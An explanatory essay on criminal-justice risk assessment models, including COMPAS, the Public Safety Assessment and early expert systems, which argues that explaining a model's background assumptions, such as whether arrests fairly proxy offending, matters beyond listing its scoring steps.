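# Explaining risk models by their assumptions and theories instead of their steps

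## What risk models are and two ways to explain them

A risk model is a rule or statistical model that uses recorded facts about a person or place to estimate how likely a future event is. The event might be a rearrest, a missed court date, a burglary on a given street, a loan default or an emergency return to hospital. Judges consider these estimates when deciding whom to release before trial, and probation services use them to decide how closely to supervise someone. Some police departments forecast crime by place. Lenders score people who apply for credit, and hospitals score patients to identify those likely to get worse.

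Nearly every American state and the federal system now use some form of these models in criminal justice, according to *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news outlet The Appeal. Desmarais and Singh (2013), in *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings*, counted at least 66 tools, including 47 that were each designed for a single jurisdiction.

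"Risk" in this setting means a frequency. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What We Mean By Risk*, a guide from the US Department of Justice, compares it to car insurance. An insurer cannot tell which drivers will crash, but it has enough past policyholders to know which combinations of age and driving record go with more crashes. Someone at "high risk" of reoffending shares recorded characteristics with past people, many of whom reoffended. This does not show what this particular person will do or how serious a new offence would be.

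### From facts to a score to a category

An invented scorecard is enough to show the mechanics. Its purpose is to estimate the chance that police will arrest someone again within two years, and it has three rules:

- 1 point for being under 25
- 1 point for each prior arrest, up to 3
- 1 point for a first arrest before the age of 18

Totals run from 0 to 5. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and a first arrest at 16 gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

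By itself the 4 is only a total. To get an estimate out of it, the makers of the card need records of people from some earlier period, old enough that the two years have run out for everyone. They work out each person's total, group people by it, and compute for every total *s*:

rate(*s*) = people with total *s* whom police rearrested within two years ÷ all people with total *s*

The results form a table of past rearrest rates, and a court reads the 22-year-old's estimate from the line for 4 points. If police rearrested 55 of every 100 people who had 4 points, the estimate is 55%. Rearrest within two years is the card's outcome variable, the recorded event that the makers fit the model to predict.

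The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts use before trial, is a real scorecard built the same way. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the body that supports the tool, lists all the points. To score the risk of a new arrest, the tool gives a defendant 2 points for being 22 or younger, 3 for a pending charge, 2 for any past sentence to incarceration, and smaller amounts for past convictions and recent missed court dates. The maximum is 13, and a conversion table turns the total into a score from 1 to 6. Past arrests add no points. If the invented 22-year-old has no convictions from either arrest, no pending charge and no missed court dates, the total is 2 out of 13, compared with 4 out of 5 on the invented card.

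These differences come from the makers' choices and data. Researchers developed the Public Safety Assessment using about 750,000 usable cases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, and kept the nine factors that best predicted the outcomes. They had to leave out about as many other cases because the defendants had stayed in jail or the records were incomplete. They then gave each factor points based on how strongly it was associated with the outcome.

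Judges usually see a risk category as well as a score, and cut-off points determine the category. Suppose that on the invented card 0 and 1 count as low risk, 2 and 3 as moderate, and 4 and 5 as high. The 22-year-old is then "high risk". Ohio's pretrial tool scores defendants from 0 to 9 and classes 6 and above as high risk. The University of Cincinnati Corrections Institute (2014) reports that 5% of low-risk, 18% of moderate-risk and 30% of high-risk defendants missed a court date or were arrested again, which means 70% of the high-risk group did neither.

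Choosing the cut-offs is partly a matter of judgement. Ohio's developers looked for natural breaks where the failure rates changed (Stanford Law School, 2019). The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment* says there is little empirical guidance on the question and advises agencies to consider how many people they have the resources to supervise, which means a person's label can depend on an agency's budget. An example in the same guide also shows how grouping changes an estimate, though the guide doesn't point this out. Its imaginary offender has a score of 6, which goes with a 60% reoffending rate. The offender also belongs to the high-risk group, scores 6 to 8, whose average rate is 80%. Both figures correctly describe past offenders, and a judge could see either.

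The same score can also indicate a different level of risk on another tool. A 7 in Ohio falls in the group with the 30% failure rate. On a Virginia pretrial tool scored from 0 to 10, 62% of defendants who scored 7 missed court or had a new arrest, according to *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010).

The last step is to attach a consequence to the score. Courts that use the Public Safety Assessment must first draw up a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains. So two counties can treat the same score differently.

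### From professional judgement to machine learning

Histories of these instruments usually divide them into "generations", a scheme that *Automated Offender Risk Assessment* (2017) credits to 1996 work by James Bonta, a Canadian corrections researcher.

The first generation was professional judgement. Parole boards, psychologists and probation officers read a file, perhaps talked to the prisoner, and decided. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) describes Illinois in the mid-1920s, when the state's prisons held more than seven thousand people and one supervisor and three assistants decided on parole. They gave each prisoner two or three minutes. The files were so disorganised that outside researchers sometimes needed a day or more to put one in order.

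One of those researchers was Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, who built the first point scale that a parole system used. He used the records of 3,000 men already on parole to work out how often men of each description had violated its terms. He gave every man one point for each of 21 factors on which he belonged to a better-than-average group. Of the men with 16 to 21 points, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with 2 to 4 points. Illinois began using the method in 1932 and 1933. As with the invented scorecard, the user adds up the points and looks up what happened to past people with the same total, except that in Burgess's scale high totals were good.

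Burgess's factors included a man's "social type", with entries such as hobo, ne'er-do-well and farm boy. Later scales dropped most such factors. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category*, the federal parole authorities tried out the Salient Factor Score in 1972 and then adopted it. It had seven items, and Harcourt points out that most of them concerned past offending. Point scales of this kind make up the second generation.

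The score on a scale made of past events hardly ever falls, which is a drawback for anyone trying to reform a prisoner. On the invented card, the 22-year-old can lose a point only by turning 25. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* identifies this inability to register change as the main weakness of the second generation. The third generation added items that can change, such as attitudes, friends and drug use. Many of these items came from theories of crime, above all social learning theory, according to which people learn to offend from those around them. Andrews, Bonta and Wormith (2006), in *The Recent Past and Near Future of Risk and/or Need Assessment*, call the second generation "atheoretical" and the third "theoretically informed". Their example of the third is the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, which two of them wrote. A fourth generation, which includes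 the commercial instrument COMPAS, ties the assessment to a plan for supervision and treatment that staff follow until the case closes.

The correlations that Andrews and colleagues collected make a strong case for point scales over unaided judgement, but not for theory-informed scales over plain ones. A correlation of 0 means no relation between assessment and later reoffending, and 1 means a perfect one. The average was 0.10 for unstructured judgement, 0.26 for the Salient Factor Score and 0.36 for the Level of Service Inventory–Revised. Another set of second-generation scales averaged 0.42, but the comparison is rough because those studies covered mentally disordered offenders and sex offenders.

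Machine learning is a way of building a model, not a view about what should go into one, so it does not fit neatly into the four generations. The makers supply a large table of past cases, with one row per person listing the facts known at the time and the outcome that followed. A program then finds the weights that best predict the outcome from those facts. The Appeal notes that this covers everything from the regression taught in an introductory statistics course to far more elaborate methods. A simple method may produce a list of weights that fits on a page, while an elaborate one may produce hundreds of branching rules. In those rules, the effect of one more arrest depends on age, the kind of charge and much else, and nobody could calculate the score by hand.

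### Two kinds of explanation

Suppose the 22-year-old asks why the report to the judge reads "high risk". One answer is a procedural explanation, which lists the inputs, weights and operations that produced the score. The 22-year-old got one point for age, two for the two prior arrests and one for the arrest at 16, for a total of 4. Police rearrested 55% of the people who scored 4 in the past, and the cut-offs put a 4 in the high category. The 22-year-old can check every part of this. If one of the two arrests belongs to somebody else with the same name, the total drops to 3 and the category to moderate.

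Some courts must already give this kind of explanation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts that use the Public Safety Assessment to include the person's three scores and their results on all nine factors in every report.

The other answer is an explanation by assumptions, which sets out what has to be true for the 4 to be worth acting on. A background assumption is a claim about the world, the data or the use of the score that must hold for the model to work. The two points for prior arrests depend on one. Nobody can observe how many offences the 22-year-old has committed, so the makers of the card count arrests. Arrests are a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of one that cannot be observed. Using this proxy to compare two people is fair only if their offences are about equally likely to lead to arrest. Suppose police patrol the 22-year-old's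 neighbourhood so heavily that an offence there is twice as likely to lead to an arrest as one across town. Two arrests there may then reflect the same amount of offending as one arrest across town, but the card gives two points for them instead of one. The 55% may still be a good estimate of the chance of rearrest, because the patrols will probably be there next year too, but it is a poor guide to offending, which is presumably what the judge wants to know about.

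Some background assumptions come from a domain theory, a general account of why the predicted event happens. The theory can be informal, and the model's makers may not have written it down. For example, the point that the card adds for a first arrest before 18 could rest on the theory that people who start early have a lasting disposition to offend. Or it could rest on the theory that an early arrest itself does damage, because the teenager misses school, loses work and becomes known to the local police. Both theories support adding the same point, but they suggest quite different responses from a court.

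Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, illustrate the difficulty with a defendant whose "high risk" label means a 45% chance of arrest within a year. That figure might reflect the defendant's character or their situation. For example, a starving person left alone with someone else's sandwich is at high risk of stealing it, and the sensible response is to feed them. Stevenson and Cox find that the researchers who followed Burgess in the 1930s and 1940s argued at length over how many factors to include and how to weight them, but hardly at all over what the total was supposed to measure.

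The two kinds of explanation are compatible. A court could print both on the same sheet, since nothing in the sum 1 + 2 + 1 contradicts a statement about patrols or early arrests. The dispute is over whether a procedural explanation can replace an explanation by assumptions. One can reasonably argue that it can, at least for a card this simple. A defence lawyer who sees the items and points can tell that arrests count and can raise the matter of patrols unprompted, and the table of past rates shows whether the totals track rearrest, whatever anyone believes about the causes. The argument against is that the sum is 4 whether or not police patrol evenly, and whichever theory of early arrest is right, so a lawyer who raises either matter must have learned about it from something other than the list of steps.

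## What a list of steps shows and what it leaves out

A list of steps is most useful when one of the inputs is wrong. In 2016 New York's parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high score on COMPAS. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the assessment's answers. But the company that makes COMPAS keeps the weights secret, so he could not prove how much the mistake had added to his score. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), he could not persuade anyone to correct the mistake.

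Rodríguez got a rough answer by comparing his COMPAS results with those of other prisoners he knew who had similar backgrounds. According to an article by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, quoted on the sociology site The Society Pages, one man's answers matched his except on question 19, which asked whether the prisoner appeared to have notable disciplinary issues. When staff reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer, the total fell from 8 to 1. If the company had published the weights, Rodríguez could have calculated his score on one sheet of paper. He went back to the board in 2017 with the faulty score still on file, argued for release in spite of it, and left prison that May.

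Rodríguez at least had a board that could overrule the score. ProPublica (2025) reported that a Louisiana law uses an algorithm to bar thousands of prisoners from a chance at early release. An undetected input error matters more there because the prisoner can't offset it by arguing well at a hearing.

### The case for models that people can read

In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for models whose steps everyone can see from the start. She uses "black box" for a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. She objects to the common remedy of building a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and offering it as the explanation. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, while one that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation in one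 case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which.

An imitation can also match the original model's predictions while using different factors. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a fairly accurate imitation could contain the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". A judge who read that rule would wrongly think the original model uses race.

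The usual defence of black boxes is that they predict better. Rudin replies that simple and complicated methods tend to perform about equally well on tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and conviction counts. The main exhibit is a model with three rules, which a machine-learning program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
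- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everybody else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its error rates on the Broward County data were similar to those of the rules. The 22-year-old from the invented scorecard would fall under the middle rule if the court counts two arrests as two prior offences. The comparison covers only one county, and COMPAS's makers dispute Rudin's account of their tool. But Rudin also cites studies that reached much the same result for other types of crime and other methods.

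Readable steps also help a judge account for what the model leaves out. COMPAS omits the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge has to consider it separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission. They would see it at once from a list of the model's factors.

Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation doesn't always have to follow the model's actual steps. Officials normally explain decisions by citing beliefs and aims. A judge might have been lenient because the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate them. We accept this explanation without knowing what happened in the judge's brain. According to Zerilli, a similar account of a neural network is often enough to assess whether its decision is justified, as long as the account matches how the network behaves. In Rodríguez's case, the explanation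 "the score is high because of disciplinary issues" would have helped him find the right question, but he needed the weights to learn that the answer could move a score from 8 to 1.

The best evidence that readable steps can also reveal assumptions comes from Rudin's own work on predicting electrical failures in New York City. The methods the team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the results and going back to the data, which led the team to correct errors and discover that they had been wrong about some of the ways the data were produced. Sometimes a step looks odd to someone who knows the subject, and that person looks for the cause. An assumption is harder to notice when the step looks sensible, such as adding a point for each prior arrest.

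### One score under two theories

The doubt about uneven patrols amounts to a theory of why past arrests predict future ones. Under this policing theory, arrests indicate how closely the police watch a person, while under the rival disposition theory they indicate a lasting tendency to offend. Simple algebra shows why the scorecard fits both theories.

Let *n* be the average number of offences a person commits in two years, and *q* the chance that any one offence leads to an arrest. The person then has *n* × *q* arrests on average. If offences happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one arrest in the two years is:

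P = 1 − e^(−*nq*)

As before, police rearrested 55% of people with 4 points. Suppose they rearrested 18% of people with 1 point. These rates correspond to averages of 0.8 and 0.2 arrests per person. Because the records contain only arrests, we can use them to estimate the product *nq*, but not *n* or *q* separately. An average of 0.8 could come from 8 offences with a 10% chance of arrest each, or from 4 offences with a 20% chance each.

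Here are the two theories in their purest form:

- **Disposition:** An offence has a 10% chance of leading to arrest anywhere in town. People with 4 points commit 8 offences in two years, and people with 1 point commit 2.
- **Policing:** Everyone commits 4 offences. People with 4 points live where patrols are heavy and the chance of arrest is 20%. People with 1 point live across town, where it is 5%.

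Real towns are presumably somewhere in between, but the theories differ on offending. Under the disposition theory, the 22-year-old with 4 points commits four times as many offences as someone with 1 point, whereas under the policing theory they commit the same number.

The theories predict different numbers of arrests only when something changes. If the 22-year-old moves across town, the disposition theory still predicts an average of 8 × 0.10 = 0.8 arrests and a 55% chance of rearrest, while the policing theory predicts that the average falls to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 and the chance to 18%. If the police instead spread their patrols evenly, the disposition theory predicts no change, because it assumes the chance of arrest was already even. On the policing theory, the chance of arrest becomes 12.5% for everyone (if the two neighbourhoods are the same size and total arrests stay the same), which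 gives the 22-year-old an average of 0.5 arrests and a 39% chance of rearrest.

| Situation of a person with 4 points | Estimate from the card | True rate, disposition theory | True rate, policing theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Police spread patrols evenly | 55% | 55% | 39% |
| The person moves across town | 55% | 55% | 18% |

The steps are identical in all three situations, and every input is correct.

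Some changes in policing would not tell us which theory is right. If the police made arrests half as likely everywhere, the average would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 under both theories and the true rate would fall to 33%, so the card would be wrong by the same amount either way.

An ordinary accuracy check would not help either. If researchers tested the card on new people from the same town, under the same patrols, they would find a 55% rearrest rate among those with 4 points whichever theory was correct, and the card would pass. To tell the theories apart, they would have to follow people who moved, or compare arrests before and after a change in patrols. These studies are feasible, but researchers could not tell from the list of points that they are worth doing.

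### Rules without their reasons

Builders of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, encountered the same gap around 1980. One such program, MYCIN, advised doctors on treating infections. When it asked for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that the rule served. MYCIN could show this information for every step.

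William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that displaying the rules did not teach them much. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8, because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason. It could apply the rule without it, since the link between the drug and the teeth is the same for every young patient.

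Knowing the reason for a rule matters when a case is unusual. If a child has an infection that could be fatal, a doctor who knows that tetracycline discolours children's teeth may decide to prescribe it anyway, because the infection is the greater harm. A doctor who knows only the rule against prescribing it to children has no basis for making that judgement. Clancey also describes an outbreak of a form of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, among people who hadn't visited the San Joaquin Valley, where it is normally caught. Unusual winds had carried the organisms to the coast, so a rule that relied on travel to the valley would have failed. On the policing theory, the points for arrests fail in a similar way when someone moves house.

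One of MYCIN's rules gave E. coli a weight of 0.4 as a possible cause of bacterial meningitis in patients on steroids. Clancey found that such weights generally combined probability with a judgement about costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment. A doctor therefore can't tell from the 0.4 alone how strong the evidence is.

William Swartout, then at MIT, built a system that kept the reasons for its steps (*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, 1981). He started from an existing program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. That program could translate its own code into English, reporting, for example, that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if a patient's blood calcium was above 10. When Swartout had medical students and doctors try it in 1979, one of them asked why it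 was temporarily reducing the dose, and the program could not explain. Swartout compares this to following a recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for.

The new system, XPLAIN, wrote the dosing program itself from causal facts and general principles of treatment. One fact was that high calcium makes parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacemaking, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. One principle was that if a drug and something about the patient can both cause the same danger, the patient should get less of the drug. XPLAIN searched the facts for everything that fitted this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a dosing step for each. It also recorded how it had derived every step. So when a doctor asked why it needed the calcium level, it could explain that high calcium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect on the heart, and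 that it would therefore lower the dose.

The old program also lowered the dose for advanced age and poor thyroid function because it treated them as increasing sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout came to think the program had misclassified these conditions, which mostly slow the removal of the drug through the kidneys. A reader could have studied the old list of steps for a long time without noticing the error, because "check sensitivity due to advanced age" looks reasonable.

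It would be hard to do the same for a model of rearrest. Swartout could draw on physiology that doctors broadly agreed about, and nobody has a comparable set of facts about crime. XPLAIN also derived its steps from its reasons, so the two always matched. Developers of risk models usually derive the weights from data and write down any reasons separately. Swartout warns that when programmers type in explanations separately by hand, an explanation can become false because someone changes the program without changing the text.

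Experts may not be able to supply the reasons either. Clancey reports that doctors who followed a rule and believed in it often couldn't say why it was correct, or gave a reason so slowly that they clearly hadn't been using it. A satisfying reason can also be false. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests a bacterial infection because bacteria eat glucose. Research has discredited this explanation, though it is still a good way to remember the rule.

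*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of the steps behind a conclusion, a justification that gave grounds for it, and an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justification changed their attitudes the most.

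The sample was small and came from one profession. More importantly, the experiment measured the auditors' acceptance of advice, not whether they accepted good advice and rejected bad. Ye and Johnson expect the result to carry over to other fields where decisions are very important, rest on judgement and are hard to verify. Parole is such a field, and a persuasive but false reason could do a lot of harm there because the board may never find out that it was false.

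### A theory of crime or the developers' reasons

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two reasons a model can be hard to understand. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so many, so complex and so interdependent that nobody can follow them. Simplifying the model solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the model is non-intuitive, meaning that people can follow the rules but can't make sense of the statistical relationships behind them.

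An old credit scorecard shows how someone can see the rules and still be puzzled by them. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 after six months, and 27 after a year and a half. They could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Anyone can look up their own points on this card, but they can only guess why a person who has just moved in should be a better risk than one who has stayed for two years.

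Selbst and Barocas argue that people who judge a model by reading it rely on intuition to fill in the reasons. Sometimes this works very well. Researchers found that a readable model of pneumonia had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk of death, which would make anyone who knows a little about asthma suspicious. The link arose because patients with asthma had gone to hospital sooner and received more intensive care. But if the model had linked skin cancer to lower risk, a doctor would have had no idea whether this was an error or a discovery.

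People can also accept an explanation too easily because it fits their intuition. In a well-known example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. This seems easy to explain, since wolves live in snowy places. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They suspect they would have found the opposite story just as convincing.

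This bears on Rudin's readable models too. Selbst and Barocas note that in related work on reoffending, Rudin and colleagues used only facts that each have an intuitive connection to the outcome. Rudin's definition of an interpretable model also allows for constraints based on knowledge of the field, for example that the estimate must never fall as a certain input rises. So these models are easy to accept partly because people built beliefs about crime into them before the program looked for any rules. A three-rule model based on shoe size would be just as short, but it would lack an intuitive connection to reoffending.

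Selbst and Barocas conclude that understanding why a model has the rules it does requires looking at how people developed it. They want developers to document the values and constraints they worked under, how these shaped the model, and how its output feeds into decisions. This is less than a theory of the domain, as their main example shows. A lender's credit model uses social media data and turns down black applicants at a higher rate. The applicants sue, and their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. The engineer doesn't know. Some legal scholars think the lender should lose at this point. Selbst and Barocas would let the engineer explain that the team tested the model with and without the data, and that including it reduced the racial disparity. Or the engineer might explain that the team considered more intuitive facts but found them too expensive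 to collect. The court could weigh these reasons, whether or not it accepted them, without anyone knowing why social media use predicts default.

That seems right for the question in the lawsuit, which is whether the lender had a good enough reason to use the data, but it doesn't work for every question. Suppose the record for MYCIN's tetracycline rule read "all the specialists we interviewed gave us this rule". This could be a true and complete account of how the rule got into the program, but it would be useless to a doctor with a dying child, who needs to know that tetracycline can stain a child's teeth. Similarly, the makers of the scorecard might explain that they counted arrests because the court database contained them and they improved the predictions. A judge would learn why arrests are on the card, but not whether to trust the 55% for someone who has just moved across town.

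The judge doesn't need a full theory of crime, though, only the claim that an offence is about equally likely to lead to arrest wherever in town a person lives. Criminologists who disagree completely about why people offend can still agree on whether that claim is true. The court needs a theory only when it wants to reduce the risk, as with the starving person and the sandwich.

Selbst and Barocas could reply that good documentation would contain the claim about arrests anyway. They want developers to explain their choice of outcome and training data, and a developer who explains why the card predicts arrests will probably have to discuss what arrests stand for. But the developer might honestly answer that arrests were the only outcome available, since cost and convenience are among the constraints Selbst and Barocas want on the record. To be sure of getting the claim about arrests, one has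 to ask for it separately.

Asking developers for it brings back the problem of the glucose story, since they can always think of something plausible to write. In 1983, Clancey treated the justification of a rule as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, instead calls it a "design rationale", a record that helps people improve the model later, and adds that one can produce any number of rationales for or against the same rule. The claim about arrests differs from a merely plausible story because people could notice if it were false. If it is true, police should rearrest about 55% of the people with 4 points who move across town, and a researcher with two years of address records could count them.

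## Assumptions in what a model predicts and how its score is used

The 55% on the invented scorecard is a rate of rearrest, not of offending. Setting aside how many offences a person commits, and asking only whether they offend at all within two years, the two are related like this:

P(rearrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence)

The last term is the probability that police arrest a person who has offended. The formula leaves out arrests of people for something they didn't do, which would add another term.

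Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups offend. In the first group police arrest 20% of those who offend, and in the second they arrest 40%. The recorded risks are then:

- first group: 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%
- second group: 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%

The second group's recorded risk is twice as high, although its members are no more likely to offend. A 10% cut-off would label only the second group "high risk". A group can even have a higher recorded risk when its members offend less. If 20% of the second group offended instead of 30%, its recorded risk would be 8%, still above the first group's 6%.

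Researchers can also run the calculation in reverse. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimates the number of crimes by dividing arrests by the arrest rate, separately for each type of offence and for groups defined by age, gender and race. The arrests come from Harris County, Texas, and the arrest rates rely on national surveys about crime and drug use. The method depends heavily on these surveys. In the example, dividing 12% by the correct arrest rate of 0.40 gives the true offending rate of 30%, but a researcher who used an arrest rate of 0.30 would conclude that 40% of the group offends.

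It is unclear how much this matters for the tools that courts use. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the extensive research on racial differences in how well arrests measure crime, and found that few researchers had tried to measure how much bias these differences create in risk scores. Most tests for bias treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. A model that output 6% and 12% could pass such a test, since both figures accurately predict arrest.

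One possible remedy is to predict only arrests for violent crime, on the theory that police treat serious offences more evenly. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites research that found the chance of arrest for a violent offence still varies with features of the offence, including race.

Similarly, people often describe models of missed court dates as predicting "flight risk", but Bao and colleagues point out that defendants also miss court because of work, transport and scheduling. In the data, someone who couldn't get the morning off looks the same as someone who fled the state. A text message or free childcare at the courthouse might be enough to get the first person to court.

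### Measurement models

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call such a thing a construct, and the statistical link between it and the recorded data a measurement model. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this approach to risk scores.

They begin with height. Each reading from a ruler is the true height plus some error:

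reading = true height + error

If measurement errors are random, the average of many readings gets close to the truth. But on dating profiles, both men and women exaggerate their height, and men exaggerate more. Averaging more profiles won't remove this error, and a comparison of men's and women's heights will be wrong.

If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, arrests are more like the dating profiles than the ruler. A million more records from the two groups above would make the estimates of 6% and 12% more precise, but wouldn't bring them closer to 30%.

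Jacobs and Wallach then ask how to tell whether a measure captures its construct, a quality called construct validity. They divide it into seven aspects, and COMPAS does better on some than on others. Its scores probably look plausible, since the tool draws on several theories of crime. They would probably also agree with the scores of other tools, but this is weak evidence of validity if those tools use arrests too. The main problem is the measure's content, because the COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. This definition includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest.

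Another check, which has worked well in medicine, is to compare the measure with relevant facts that its makers did not use. Some American health systems use models to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict patients' future costs instead. People with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people with good access. Researchers compared one model's predictions with patients' health and found that black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were black.

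This is harder to do for crime, because offending has no separate record equivalent to a patient's medical tests. The closest substitute is to ask people what they have done. Bao and colleagues report that including these answers makes measures of violence and crime more accurate, though people on probation have an obvious reason not to be frank.

Jacobs and Wallach also claim that COMPAS can only make racist policing worse, because it uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Uneven policing can affect court decisions through the score. But whether defendants end up worse off depends on what judges would have done without the score, and they would have had the same arrest records.

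### What developers decide

The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, read the documentation of several sentencing tools to identify the choices their developers had made. The table shows some of these choices as of 2017. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide is a Canadian tool for predicting violent offences.

| Tool | Outcome | Period | People in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
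| Ohio's community supervision tool | Arrest for a new crime | 1 year | 681 adults referred to probation |
| COMPAS | Any arrest, for a felony or misdemeanour | About 2 years | 30,000 presentence and probation cases |
| Pennsylvania's sentencing tool | Rearrest, or return to prison for breaking the terms of release | 3 years | 41,563 people with presentence reports |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | New charge for a violent offence | 5 years | People in two Canadian studies |

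Ohio's developers also collected data on convictions, probation violations and breaches of institutional rules. They chose arrest mainly because waiting for later stages of the criminal process would have lengthened the study, and they added that arrests are relevant to public safety. The developers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide preferred charges to convictions because they thought charges involved less measurement error. Eaglin found no explanation from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission or the company behind COMPAS for their choices.

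Ohio's main reason makes sense for a research team with a deadline, but it doesn't address whether arrests reflect offending. An arrest counts as recidivism even if prosecutors never bring a charge or a court later clears the person. The Canadian developers had to make finer judgements, and they counted threats and other assaults without physical contact, as well as violence inside institutions if research assistants thought it would have led to charges outside.

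The period makes a large difference to the number a judge sees. Suppose the 22-year-old with 4 points is arrested at a steady average rate of 0.8 times every two years, as in the earlier calculation. The chance of at least one arrest is 33% over one year, 55% over two, 70% over three and 86% over five. According to *Forks Over Knives* (2020), predicting how long someone will go before reoffending also calls for a different type of model from predicting whether they will reoffend within five years.

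Even when a prediction period is clearly stated, the data may not match it. ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, which researchers often use to test new methods, follows people for different lengths of time depending on whether police rearrested them. Bao and colleagues also note that its two-year window includes arrests after the original case had closed, which makes it a poor test of behaviour before trial.

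Developers also assume that people outside their sample have the same chance of rearrest as people in it with the same score. Pennsylvania's developers used data from four of the state's 67 counties. Ohio's used 14 of 88 and looked for geographic variety. If police in a county outside Pennsylvania's sample make arrests for twice the share of offences than in the sampled counties, the tool will underestimate rearrests there, even if people offend at the same rate.

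Developers must also decide what to do about bad records. Eaglin imagines a file in which a 27-year-old has just completed a 100-year sentence. One researcher might change the sentence to ten years, another to one year, and a third might drop the case from the data. A single case hardly matters in a large dataset, but without detailed disclosure nobody outside the team knows how many such cases there were.

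Finally, someone has to decide which probabilities count as high. Eaglin asks whether a 10% chance of reoffending, or a 15% chance, is low enough for a court not to order extra supervision. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% on one tool to 42% on another. Where the line belongs depends on how much risk a community will accept in exchange for locking up fewer people, so more data can't settle it. Eaglin objects that developers often draw the line with no guidance from the law. By contrast, when a legislature sets a mandatory penalty for a certain offence, anyone can read the rule and object to it.

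### When the score affects the outcome

Once judges start acting on a risk score, it can help cause or prevent the event it predicts, which philosophers call a performative effect. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen 2023) illustrates this with a fictional 18-year-old, Terrell, whom police arrest for possessing methamphetamine with intent to sell. He has no criminal record, but a risk tool gives him a high score, so the judge rules out probation and imposes the maximum sentence of five years. In prison, a cellmate blackmails him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man who is said to owe the gang money. A researcher checking the tool would count his high score as a correct prediction.

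The story requires two causal links, the first of which is that scores affect sentences. In Wisconsin, a court cited COMPAS among its reasons for denying probation to Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the court said it would have imposed the same one without considering the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen object that the court should have asked whether it would have done so if the scores had been low. The state's Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS as one factor among many.

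The second link is that prison makes people more likely to offend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies that compared otherwise similar defendants who did and didn't go to prison, and others that found harmful effects from even short periods in jail before trial. People in prison can lose their jobs, housing and family ties, and they meet other offenders. The effect presumably varies a lot between people and prisons, but the argument only requires it to be substantial for some of them.

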